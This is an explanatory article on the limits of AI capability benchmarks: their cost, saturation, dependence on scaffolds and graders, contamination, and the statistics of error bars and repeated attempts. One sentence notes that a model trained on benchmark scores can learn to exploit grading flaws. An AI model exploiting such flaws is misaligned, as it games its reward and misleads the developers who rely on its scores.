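# What limits evaluation signals for AI capabilities: cost, decay, dependence on context and repeated testing

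## How a capability score is produced and how it can go wrong

A capability evaluation tests how well an AI system does some kind of work, such as answering physics questions or repairing software. Most are benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring a system's answers, and researchers share it so they can compare systems. The score is one kind of evaluation signal, which is any result that people use to judge or improve an AI system. Other kinds include an expert's grade and the reward a model receives during training.

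Benchmark scores are central to company releases and safety assessments. The European Union's AI Act also relies on them to classify general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, as *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) pointed out. The evaluation methods are less settled than these uses suggest. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation are only beginning to emerge.

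### From a capability to a number

The example in this section is an invented benchmark of 200 coding tasks, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. Each task costs $1,000 to write and check. Each attempt by a model at a task costs $20, including grading, and current models pass about half the time.

Evaluators have to decide what to measure before they write any tasks. "Coding ability" is too vague to test, so they might choose to measure how well a model fixes bugs in medium-sized Python programs. Measurement specialists call such a target a construct. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to settle their purpose before choosing a construct, because the purpose affects every later choice, from selecting tests to scoring answers. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members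 are nine countries and the European Union.

The designers then write the tasks, each of which is a question or assignment with a rule for judging the answer. Here, each task consists of a faulty program, a description of the fault and a set of automatic checks that the repaired program must pass. The description must mention everything the checks require, and it is easy to leave something out. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer work. If a task calls for a script without specifying where to save it, and the checks look in one particular place, a competent system can fail. By the time the designers have 200 usable tasks, they have spent $200,000 without testing a model.

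A language model by itself only produces text. To repair a program, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and lets it act in steps, such as opening a file, changing a line, running the program and trying again. The score therefore measures the model and the scaffold together. One try by one system at one task is called an attempt. The same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so evaluators often pay for several. They may also use elicitation, which means trying to get the model's best performance, for instance by rewriting the instructions or allowing more computation. A single attempt at each of the 200 tasks costs $4,000.

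A grader then decides whether each attempt succeeded. In the invented benchmark, the grader is a program that runs the checks. Programs are cheap and consistent, but they can reject a valid answer in a form that nobody anticipated. Human experts handle such answers better but cost much more. Another AI model can also do the grading, but evaluators then have to check its verdicts against human ones. The designers must also choose what the grader checks. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking system reports a successful booking at the end of its run, and the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Even a sensible rule can mark a good solution as a failure. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking task as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result.

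An attempt can be scored as a failure because of the evaluation rather than the model. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit of physics benchmarks, found that some apparent failures were real model errors, while others came from defective problems or reference solutions. In other cases the grader rejected a correct answer, often because the model had written an equivalent formula in a different form. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) adds some mechanical causes. A limit on output length can cut a response off before it reaches the answer, and two programs for extracting the final answer can lead to different marks for the same text.

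The last step is to combine the results. If every task counts equally and each attempt earns either 0 or 1, the mean is the accuracy score, so a model that passes 100 of the 200 tasks scores 50%. Other ways of combining the same kind of data give very different numbers. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each task on each independent attempt, and gets three attempts, it will solve a task at least once 87.5% of the time but succeed on all three attempts only 12.5% of the time. The higher figure is useful for someone who can pick out the good solution among several, and the lower one for someone who needs the system to work every time.

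### Three uses of one number

The same benchmark score can be used to compare models, to decide whether a model has a particular ability, or to train a better model. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets out one leading account of validity, in which validity is a property of how a score is interpreted or used, not of the test itself. This seems right for benchmarks, because the same error can be harmless in one use and serious in another.

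Of the uses of a capability score, comparing models is the least affected by measurement error. If an awkwardly worded instruction lowers every model's score by four points, the gap between any two models stays the same. The evaluator mainly needs equal conditions, and Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks independently, considers a standard scaffold usually enough for this purpose (*Why benchmarking is hard*). But the errors cancel only when they are equal across models. A scaffold whose tools happen to suit one company's models will favour that company.

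Deciding whether a model has an ability is harder than comparing two models, because in a comparison the errors can cancel. Evaluators usually face this question in safety work, where they compare a result with a threshold. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes the threshold as the level at which a capability becomes dangerous, and recommends that experts agree on whether the measured capability exceeds it. For this purpose, Epoch AI favours the strongest available products over a standard scaffold, since the aim is to measure the model at its best.

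A genuine success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators did not find the right instructions or tools. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls it a commonplace that tests give only a lower bound on capability. Even that bound fails if the model had already seen the answer. When a strong model fails every one of many attempts at a task, Anthropic advises checking the task first, because a broken task is the most common reason.

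Developers can use test results to train the model being tested. They can use a score directly as a reward, which makes the behaviour that earned it more likely, or they can look for weak areas in the results and collect training data for them. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) takes the second approach. It groups similar tasks before diagnosing a weakness, because a single failure may come from ambiguous wording or a mistake in reading the answer. A grading flaw that would barely affect a comparison is more serious in training, because the model can learn to exploit it.

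### The four limits

Each data point takes money and time. *EvalResearchBench* (2026) separates the cost of building an evaluation from the cost of running it. The invented benchmark costs $200,000 to build and $4,000 for each pass through the tasks. The budget limits the number of tasks and attempts, and so the precision of the score. It also limits how much elicitation the evaluators can try.

Results go out of date. As models improve, a test becomes saturated: the best models score near the maximum, and the test can no longer distinguish between them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that evaluations meant to be challenging for years were becoming saturated within months. The tested product can also change, as can the facts and software that a task depends on. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) therefore treats a benchmark's validity as something that progress uses up.

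A capability score can change with the instructions, the tools, the computing budget, the grader and the company that hosts the model. Because these conditions differ from those of ordinary use, a score that is sound within the test may still have poor external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the test.

Repeated use makes a test less trustworthy. One risk is contamination, in which the test's questions or answers reach the model during training or during the test itself. A held-out test, whose tasks developers never see, reduces that risk, but it does not prevent adaptive overfitting, where scores become inflated because developers choose or change models based on earlier results on the same test. A team that scores twenty versions of a model and keeps the best one has selected partly for luck, even if nobody on the team has read the questions.

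### A sum of errors

A simple sum puts these limits in one place:

**observed score = capability under the intended conditions + effect of the test setting + change since the test was made + inflation from exposure and selection + sampling noise**

Evaluators want to measure a model's capability under the intended conditions, meaning its pass rate on an unlimited supply of tasks of the intended kind, with the tools, instructions and computing budget they care about. A team choosing a coding assistant for its staff will choose different conditions from a team looking for the most a model can do, so the same score can be nearly right for one team and far off for the other.

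The test setting, which includes the scaffold, the amount of elicitation and any grading faults, can push the score up or down, as can changes since the test was made. Exposure and selection normally push it up. Sampling noise is the chance variation that comes from which tasks happen to be in the test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is less certain, because a different 200 tasks would have given a different score. The standard error measures this uncertainty as the typical distance between the measured score and the score that unlimited tasks of the same kind would give. Cost affects the score only indirectly, by limiting how far an evaluator can reduce or measure the other factors.

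The sum is a variation on an old one. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed in the early twentieth century for tests of people, treats a score as a true score plus random error, where the error averages out to zero and has nothing to do with the person's ability. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that current AI systems violate those assumptions. Rephrasing a question or changing a setting can shift a model's performance systematically, so they propose a fuller equation for the score on task *i*:

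φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here φᵢ is the observed score and θᵢ is the underlying capability on that task. The next three terms are systematic shifts caused by the wording of the task (xᵢ), settings such as the randomness of the model's output (h), and the surrounding context (c). εᵢ is the remaining random error, and the dots stand for other influences.

Adding tasks, the usual remedy for an uncertain score, reduces random error but not systematic error. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied benchmarks graded by an AI model and found that with a single grader, reliability levels off as tasks are added, because the grader's bias towards particular systems does not average out. How much this matters depends on the design. With current graders, reliability levelled off above the conventional standard on three of four task sets, and the problem almost disappeared when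 the grader compared two answers side by side.

The largest source of error also varies between benchmarks. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, traced the uncertainty in an average score to its sources. On a safety benchmark with AI graders, the choice of grader accounted for about 44% of the variance, a standard measure of spread, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, differences between the questions accounted for about 80%. Paying for more questions would therefore have reduced the uncertainty substantially on MMLU but only slightly on the safety benchmark.

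The plus signs are a simplification, because the terms interact. If someone posts the answers to the coding tasks online, a scaffold with web search may find them during the test, while the same model without web search gains nothing unless the answers were in its training data. The inflation from exposure therefore depends on the test setting. Saturation also fits the sum badly, because it flattens the scale instead of adding to the score. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an online essay, compares a benchmark to an instrument that responds only within a certain range. Above that range, a large gain in capability produces almost no change in the reading.

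No one can recover the terms from one score, either. Suppose a model gets 55% on the invented benchmark. Its capability under the intended conditions might be 50%, with 4 points added by a generous scaffold and 5 by leaked answers, and 2 lost to outdated tasks and 2 to bad luck. It might also be 60%, with a poor scaffold lowering the score by 6 points and good luck raising it by 1. Jo and Wilson point out that in their own equation, the data are not enough to separate the capability from the shifts caused by rewording unless one assumes that those shifts average out to zero.

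Evaluators can learn more by changing one condition at a time, but each check costs money. A single pass with a second scaffold would cost $4,000. Testing for leaked answers with 200 newly written tasks would cost $204,000, and the result would also have sampling noise.

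## What each evaluation data point costs

The designers of the invented benchmark pay its $200,000 construction cost once, and another $4,000 for each pass of a model through the tasks. If M models make k attempts at each of N tasks, the whole bill is:

**total cost = construction + M × N × k × (running + grading, per attempt)**

With a single model and a single attempt per task, each data point costs $1,020. If fifty models take the test, construction and running each cost $200,000 in total, and a data point costs $40. If the test saturates after only five models, a data point costs $220. The designers therefore commit most of the money before they know what each data point will cost.

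### Where the money and time go

PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark, has most of these costs on a larger scale. An AI system has to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, including writing the code and running the experiments. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) report in *PaperBench* that writing the grading rubrics was the most time-consuming part of building the benchmark. They split the 20 replications into 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria and wrote each rubric with one of the replicated paper's original authors. Each rubric took an expert several full days of work, spread over several weeks from the first reading to the final sign-off. A bigger budget can pay for more expert days, but it probably does less to shorten those weeks, because each round of review has to wait for the previous one.

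Evaluators often also pay people to attempt the tasks, because a model's score of 21% is hard to interpret without knowing how an expert would score. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a machine-learning PhD or were working towards one. They collected three attempts at each of four papers and let the best attempt on each paper continue for up to four weeks. Such human baselines cost more when the tasks take longer. If two engineers, each paid $100 an hour, spent four hours apiece on every task in the invented benchmark, the baselines would cost $160,000. If each task took them a 40-hour week, the baselines would cost $1.6 million.

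The software around a test also takes time to set up and run. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run from Princeton University, tests AI agents, which are models working in scaffolds. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that setting up one existing benchmark could take a person-week, and running its tasks one after another could take weeks more. They wrote shared software and spread the attempts over hundreds of rented machines, which cut the running time to hours.

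Grading an attempt can cost more than running it. A human expert needs tens of hours to grade one PaperBench replication, so Starace and colleagues built an AI grader and compared its verdicts with human ones. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the grader cost about $66 per paper and scored 0.83 on F1, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. With the larger o1, it cost $830 per paper and scored 0.84.

Repeating each task multiplies the cost of both running and grading. Making eight attempts per task instead of one would raise the cost of a full pass through the hypothetical benchmark from $4,000 to $32,000.

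### Four published prices, checked

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* has the most complete list of prices. The EvalEval Coalition, a group working on AI evaluation, published it as a community article on Hugging Face in April 2026. Its main figures mostly match the original sources, but some are less typical or less independent than they look.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts, according to both the article and Kapoor and colleagues, or an average of $1.84 per attempt across nine models and nine benchmarks. A full run of the cheapest benchmark, on scientific data analysis, cost $13 on average, and a run of the most expensive, on using websites, cost over $450. The team skipped one model on the website benchmark because it expected the run to cost about $20,000.

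*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which Hugging Face cites as an independent reproduction that cost $46,000, used the leaderboard's own data after the leaderboard had added more runs. The two totals mostly cover the same spending, so the second is weaker confirmation of the first than Hugging Face suggests.

The $2,829 figure is for one run of GAIA, a test of general assistant skills such as web research. The leaderboard's page for the model, *o3 Medium (April 2025)*, lists a cost of $2,828.54 and an accuracy of 28% for that run. It covered 165 questions, at about $17 per question. But the median cost of the 23 runs listed on *GAIA Benchmark* was about $114, and the cheapest run cost $4.97 and scored 36%. Much of the gap comes from the choice of model and scaffold.

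For PaperBench the article gives about $9,500. Starace and colleagues estimated that one 12-hour attempt by o1 at one paper cost $400 in API fees, the charges for using a model over the internet. The sum is then:

- attempts: 20 papers × $400 = $8,000
- grading: 20 papers × $66 = $1,320
- total before hardware: $9,320

Each attempt also uses a graphics processor for up to 12 hours. At the article's rate of $1.50 an hour, 240 hours add $360, bringing the total to $9,680. The published $9,500 is a reasonable round figure between the two totals. It covers only one attempt per paper, but Starace and colleagues made three in their main experiment, which would cost about $28,000 per model at these prices. They also released a cheaper version that grades the code without running it, at roughly $4,200 per model. Its scores correlated only weakly with those on the full test.

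The Well is a collection of physics simulations on which researchers train models to predict how a physical system will develop. Testing a new model design on it requires repeated training, so most of the cost is hardware. The EvalEval figure is 960 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, based on 12 hours for each combination of 16 datasets and five learning rates (how strongly the model adjusts at each training step). At $2.50 an hour, that costs $2,400. *The Well* (2024) supports the 12-hour limit and the 16 datasets, but its results cover 17 experiments, which would take 1,020 hours.

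*PhysiX* (2025) gives a much lower figure for the best models from The Well, 96 H100-hours for eight datasets, because it counts only the winning run on each. The EvalEval method would give 480 hours for the same eight. The choice of method affects the article's claim that evaluation in this field takes about a hundred times as much computing as training. That claim compares one training run with 80, and a developer who would have tuned the model anyway might count many of those 80 as development.

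### Prices for longer tasks in 2026

Software tests have since moved to much longer tasks. In *MirrorCode*, which Epoch AI developed with the evaluation organisation METR, a model has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code and match the original's output exactly. One attempt at one of the largest programs cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, almost perfectly in 14 hours for $251. Epoch believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Many other software benchmarks cap spending at around $1 to $10, even for tasks that would take a person weeks.

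Epoch AI's public ranking for MirrorCode uses 30 tasks with three attempts at each, and allows up to seven days per attempt. If all 90 attempts cost as much as the gotree attempt, testing one model would cost about $22,600.

| Test | One attempt | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, average (Kapoor and colleagues) | one task | $1.84 |
| GAIA, most expensive run (*o3 Medium (April 2025)*) | one question | $17 |
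| Invented benchmark | one repaired program | $20 |
| MirrorCode, gotree (Epoch AI) | one rebuilt program | $251 |
| PaperBench, with grading (Starace and colleagues) | one replicated paper | $466 |
| MirrorCode, a very large program (Epoch AI) | one rebuilt program | $2,600 |

A whole study can cost far more than a single run. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), a study of AI agents that control robots, lasted 50 days in the autumn of 2026, cost more than $120,000 in API fees and used over 28,000 GPU-hours. These figures cover the search for better scaffolds as well as the final tests.

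Cost figures for evaluations of office work are rougher. On a podcast from Epoch AI, Tom Adamczewski, the engineer behind MirrorCode, guessed that OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on GDPval, a set of office tasks that human experts grade. His colleague Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking, noted that the Remote Labor Index gives little detail about pay for its graders, who judge AI versions of freelance projects.

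In research mathematics, ideas for problems seem to be the scarce input. Burnham's team collects unsolved problems for a benchmark called FrontierMath: Open Problems. Each problem must interest mathematicians and have a solution that a program can check. Many contributors can work at once, but Burnham reviews every problem himself. He has found AI systems poor at suggesting suitable problems.

### Cheaper models and harder tests

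Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If that rate applied to the invented benchmark, a pass at today's level of performance would cost about $308 next year and $24 the year after.

Evaluators of the newest models get little of this saving. The estimate is for the cheapest model that reaches the score, but anyone testing a new leading model has to pay its maker's price. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compares that model with its predecessor. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token, the unit of text used for billing, for the new model. On a set of coding tests, it used a third as many tokens, so at their highest settings the two models cost about the same, and the new one scored two points higher. On a broader set of tests, it saved fewer tokens, and a similar score cost more than before.

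The tasks that still separate leading models also need more work per attempt. If a new set of tasks takes 13 times as much computation as last year's, the extra computation cancels out a year of falling prices. The increase from tasks capped at $10 to one costing $2,600 is much larger, although the $2,600 attempt is an extreme case.

HELM, which Stanford researchers released in 2022, tested language models on 42 sets of questions. According to Hugging Face, it cost between $85 and $10,926 in API fees per model. PaperBench costs $9,320, which is within that range, but yields only 20 attempts. Since HELM, the price of a full evaluation seems to have changed less than the number of data points it buys.

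These figures are weak evidence for a trend, since none of them follows one kind of leading-edge test from year to year. They do suggest that checking for last year's abilities is becoming very cheap, while a test that separates the best current models still often costs thousands of dollars per model. Falling token prices also do little to reduce the cost of building benchmarks, which is mostly human work. Adamczewski guessed that AI makes him about twice as fast at building them, but added that people are bad at estimating this.

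### Why a test can be solved before its release

MirrorCode's designers expected it to be very hard for AI systems, but models solved many of its early tasks before the work was finished. Rein (2026) announced preliminary results for METR in *MirrorCode* on 10 April. The headline finding was that AI could already do some weeks-long coding tasks. The full launch followed on 26 June in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

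Models keep improving while designers build a test, but the designers have to choose its difficulty at the start. Suppose the longest task that models can complete doubles in length every four months. A team that needs eight months to build a test must then start with tasks four times as long as the current limit if the test is to be at the edge of what models can do when it is released. The designers can't try those tasks on future models, so they have to guess how difficult the tasks should be. On the Epoch AI podcast, Adamczewski said that one can underestimate AI progress even after allowing for it.

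He also thought the format suited AI systems. A MirrorCode task specifies exactly what the program must do, and the model can run the original program to compare outputs. The model can therefore track its progress and keep working for a very long time.

The early work stayed useful because the designers could make the tasks harder without changing the format. They could go from ten-line programs to hundred-thousand-line ones, and in principle to the largest software projects ever written. The public ranking now leaves out the 10 small programs among the 25. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that at launch the best model scored 56% and every model failed the most complex tasks.

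Burnham advises trying a few tasks by hand on a current model before building anything, then releasing a small batch early. More staff would also reduce some of the delay. Adamczewski was the main experienced engineer on MirrorCode and believed that having three would have sped it up a lot. Burnham also argued that a test is useful even if models solve it the day it is released, because it turns a vague impression of progress into a number. This seems right for someone asking whether AI can do a kind of work, but such a test is of little use for ranking the leading models.

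### Whether benchmark building stays affordable

Pessimists expect benchmarks to fall behind because each new test costs more than the last, takes months to build and stays useful for less time. Adamczewski agrees that costs are rising but argues that the results may also become more valuable, since knowing what AI systems can do matters more as they become more powerful. If every existing test were saturated, he said, the one team with an unsaturated test would have something extremely valuable. Burnham suggested judging benchmark spending as a share of AI companies' revenue, which makes even a test costing millions look small.

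Some evidence suggests that expensive tests can last. Burnham's example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023 that experts wrote and checked for one another. By his account, it lasted about two years, while some mathematics benchmarks lasted only until reasoning models arrived. People can also still build hard tests. The best model scored 12% on GDPx, a benchmark of professional and technical work released in November (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

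The reply makes a convincing case that society should pay for good benchmarks, but a weaker one that anyone will. A public benchmark benefits many people who contribute nothing to it, so its builders may never collect much of its value. AI companies have the money and a strong interest in measurement, but they can spend that money on private tests. Extra money also does less to shorten the calendar time, because some of the work has to be done in sequence.

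### Who can afford to test

A $9,500 evaluation is a negligible expense for a company that spends $50 million to $100 million on training a model, but it can be a serious obstacle for a university group. Hugging Face estimates that comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, would cost more than $150,000. The article lists academics, journalists and government AI safety institutes among those who run out of money before they reach the limits of their technical skill. This description fits the institutes less well, since the article also reports that the UK's institute recently ran agents for millions of steps.

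Outsiders who can pay may still depend on the companies whose models they are testing. Starace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, could not finish testing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet because Anthropic limited how many requests they could send. In another case, OpenAI gave Kapoor and colleagues API credits to evaluate its models.

Shared logs could save some of this money. A log records what a system did at each step of a task, so other researchers can study an attempt without paying to repeat it. If four groups each run the same model through the invented benchmark, they spend $16,000 in total. Sharing one set of logs would reduce that to $4,000. The EvalEval Coalition's project for this, Every Eval Ever, offers a common format and tools for converting existing results.

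Such reuse already happens. Kapoor and colleagues published all their logs, which let *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* use results from 242 runs that had cost about $46,000. Logs can also show that a result is wrong. Kapoor and colleagues found in theirs that one scaffold contained examples from the benchmark it was being tested on, so they discarded its results.

The EvalEval article predicts that using each expensive result twice would save more than all methods of shortening tests combined, but its own numbers do not support this. Using each result twice halves the cost, while the article reports that shortening agent tests cuts it by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The prediction is more plausible for tests like The Well, where the article found no general way to shorten the work.

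Logs also can't replace the first run of a new model, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard has paused its tests of new models to work on reliability. Anyone who relies on shared logs has to trust whoever produced them, and public logs can expose a test's questions and answers to future models.

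## How a limited budget limits precision

The standard error, the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited number of tasks, is easy to estimate. If a model makes one attempt at each of n unrelated tasks and passes a share p of them, then:

**standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)**

If a model passes 50% of 200 tasks, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, so here it runs from about 43% to 57%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error next to every score.

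Because n is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many tasks. Going from 200 tasks to 800 would cost the designers another $612,000, including the first model's attempts. Many real agent benchmarks are no larger than the invented one. The eight benchmarks in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* have between 45 and 307 tasks. At a pass rate near 50%, a single run has a standard error of 7.5 points on the smallest and 2.9 points on the largest.

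### Comparing two models

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a new model is 5 points better than an old one. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference that does not exist, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Statisticians call the 80% the power of the test. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²**

Here δ is the gap they want to detect, and V is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on a single task. The two numbers in brackets come from the 5% and the 80%. If each model attempts its own random set of tasks, the variances add, so V is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and each model needs about 1,570 tasks.

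Giving both models the same tasks is much cheaper. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to school exams. A student who scores 60% on last year's exam may only have had easier questions than one who scores 50% on this year's. The 10-point gap is better evidence of a difference in ability if both took the same exam. Models also tend to fail the same hard tasks, and this shared variation cancels out when evaluators subtract one model's results from the other's. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, V falls to 0.25, and the designers need to write only about 785 tasks for both models instead of 3,140.

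A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks V was close to p(1 − p), as that correlation implies. Miller also uses 0.5 in a worked example, but mistakenly says that it reduces the variance by a third, and so concludes that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. His formula gives a reduction of half, and about 727 questions.

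With only 200 shared tasks, evaluators can reliably detect only gaps of about 10 points or more. Leading models often differ by less, which is one reason *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation partly by whether the top scores are statistically distinguishable. The problem predates agents, and *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such calculations, cites a 2020 finding that standard language test sets were too small to reliably detect many of the differences that papers reported as significant.

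### Differences between tasks and luck within a task

Some of the uncertainty is luck, since a model does not always repeat its successes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. They ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature (a setting for the randomness of a model's output) ten times each, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

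Small differences early in an attempt can determine whether it succeeds. On one task, two runs of the same model produced identical text for 93 tokens. Then one run began to search for a piece of code and the other began to check the source. The first looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and succeeded.

More attempts average out this luck, but they do nothing about the choice of tasks. For n tasks with k attempts each, the variance of the score is:

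**(B + W/k)/n**

B is the variance between tasks, some of which are easier for the model than others. W is the average variance between attempts at the same task. For the invented benchmark, suppose B is 0.15 and W is 0.10, so luck makes up 40% of the variance of a single run. This share is plausible given the data from Bjarnason and colleagues. By the same formula, luck accounts for about half the variance for DeepSWE-preview, a coding model that passed 34.4% of tasks in one of their scaffolds, and about a quarter for the stronger Devstral-2 in another.

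| Design | Cost of building it and testing one model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, one attempt each | $204,000 | 3.5 points |
| 200 tasks, five attempts each | $220,000 | 2.9 points |
| 216 tasks, one attempt each | $220,000 | 3.4 points |
| 1,000 tasks, one attempt each | $1,020,000 | 1.6 points |

For the same 1,000 attempts, new tasks reduce the error far more than repeats do. Even unlimited attempts at the original 200 tasks would leave an error of 2.7 points. But new tasks are expensive to write, and an evaluator with $16,000 to spare gets more precision from four extra passes than from 16 extra tasks. The best number of attempts per task is roughly:

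**k = √((construction cost per task and model / cost per attempt) × W/B)**

This gives about six attempts with one model, or one attempt if fifty models share the construction cost. Someone who is only sampling from a large existing benchmark has no construction cost, so another task is nearly always better than another attempt.

Repeated attempts help more when evaluators compare two models on the same tasks, because much of the variation between tasks cancels out. In the invented benchmark, with a correlation of 0.5, differences between tasks contribute 0.05 to V and luck contributes 0.20. Five attempts per task reduce luck's contribution to 0.04. The evaluators could then detect a 5-point gap with about 283 tasks instead of 785, or a 6-point gap with the 200 they have. Wang found that luck usually outweighs task differences in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions,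 he estimated that the gap between two typical models must be 11 points to be significant without pairing or repeats, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that a comparison needs about 9 runs per system to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. These numbers account only for random variation between runs on a fixed set of 500 software faults. They are enough to tell which system is better on those faults, but too low to tell which is better at repairing software in general.

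Setting the temperature to zero is a poor way to remove the luck from scores. In the same experiments, scores still varied from run to run at temperature zero, and DeepSWE-preview's average in one scaffold fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller adds a statistical objection, using the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance becomes either 0 or 1. This removes the luck but triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions can't reduce that variance.

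### Related tasks

All of these formulas assume that the tasks are unrelated. Suppose the designers took five faults from each of 40 programs. A model that misunderstands a program may fail all five tasks from it, so the later tasks add little information. If results for tasks from the same program have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times what the simple formula gives. The standard error rises from 3.5 to 6.1 points, and the 200 tasks provide about as much information as 67 unrelated ones.

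Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models. The true standard error was three times the naive one on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, and nearly twice the naive one on MGSM, which repeats the same maths problems in many languages. It was only 10% larger on RACE-H, so evaluators have to check each benchmark. The correction costs nothing because it only needs a record of which questions belong together.

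Published error bars are often too small for other reasons also. Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines understate standard errors by 40 to 60%, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

### Succeeding every time

An average pass rate is a poor measure of how dependable a system is. Two models could both score 50% on the invented benchmark, one by having an even chance on every task and the other by always solving half the tasks and never solving the rest. The chance of passing a randomly chosen task five times out of five is about 3% for the first model and 50% for the second, but running each task only once can't distinguish the two models.

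Real systems fall between these extremes. DeepSWE-preview, which averaged 34.4%, solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5% on all five. On τ-bench, a test of simulated customer service, Hugging Face cites a drop from 60% for a single run to 25% for succeeding on all eight. If the system had a 60% chance on every task, it would have succeeded eight times out of eight on fewer than 2% of them, so it must have been very reliable on some tasks and erratic on others.

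Measuring reliability as the chance that a system passes a task k times in a row takes at least k attempts per task, and preferably more. If the system succeeds on c of m attempts, the standard estimate is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all m. With eight successes in ten attempts and k = 5, that is 56/252, or 22%. Hugging Face estimates that attempting every task eight times would raise the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from $40,000 to about $320,000.

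High reliability is especially expensive to confirm because failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails a given task less than 1% of the time, evaluators need about 300 attempts with no failures. For one task in the invented benchmark, that would cost $6,000, more than running all 200 tasks once.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released over about two years, with five attempts per task on GAIA and a corrected version of τ-bench. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful attempts. This score is 1 if the attempts all succeed or all fail, and close to 0 if they split about evenly. Accuracy rose a lot over the period, but consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A model that always fails also scores 1,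 so a high consistency score does not imply high accuracy. The study used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each.

### How to shorten a test

To save money, researchers have looked for ways to learn the same from fewer tasks. Most of the methods rely on results from earlier models. Many come from item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. Its simplest version, as *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) sets it out, gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty b:

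**chance of success = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))**

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and an 88% chance if its ability is two units higher. Fuller versions of this formula also account for how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones and for the chance of a lucky guess.

To use the theory, evaluators first run many existing models on the whole benchmark and estimate every task's difficulty from the results. They then choose the tasks that give the most information about a new model. In the simple version of the theory, a task's information is q(1 − q), where q is the model's chance of success. A task the model has a 50% chance of solving therefore gives about 25 times as much information as one it has a 99% chance of solving. Finally, evaluators run the new model on the chosen tasks and find the ability level that best explains its results.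 They can then convert that level into a predicted score on the full benchmark.

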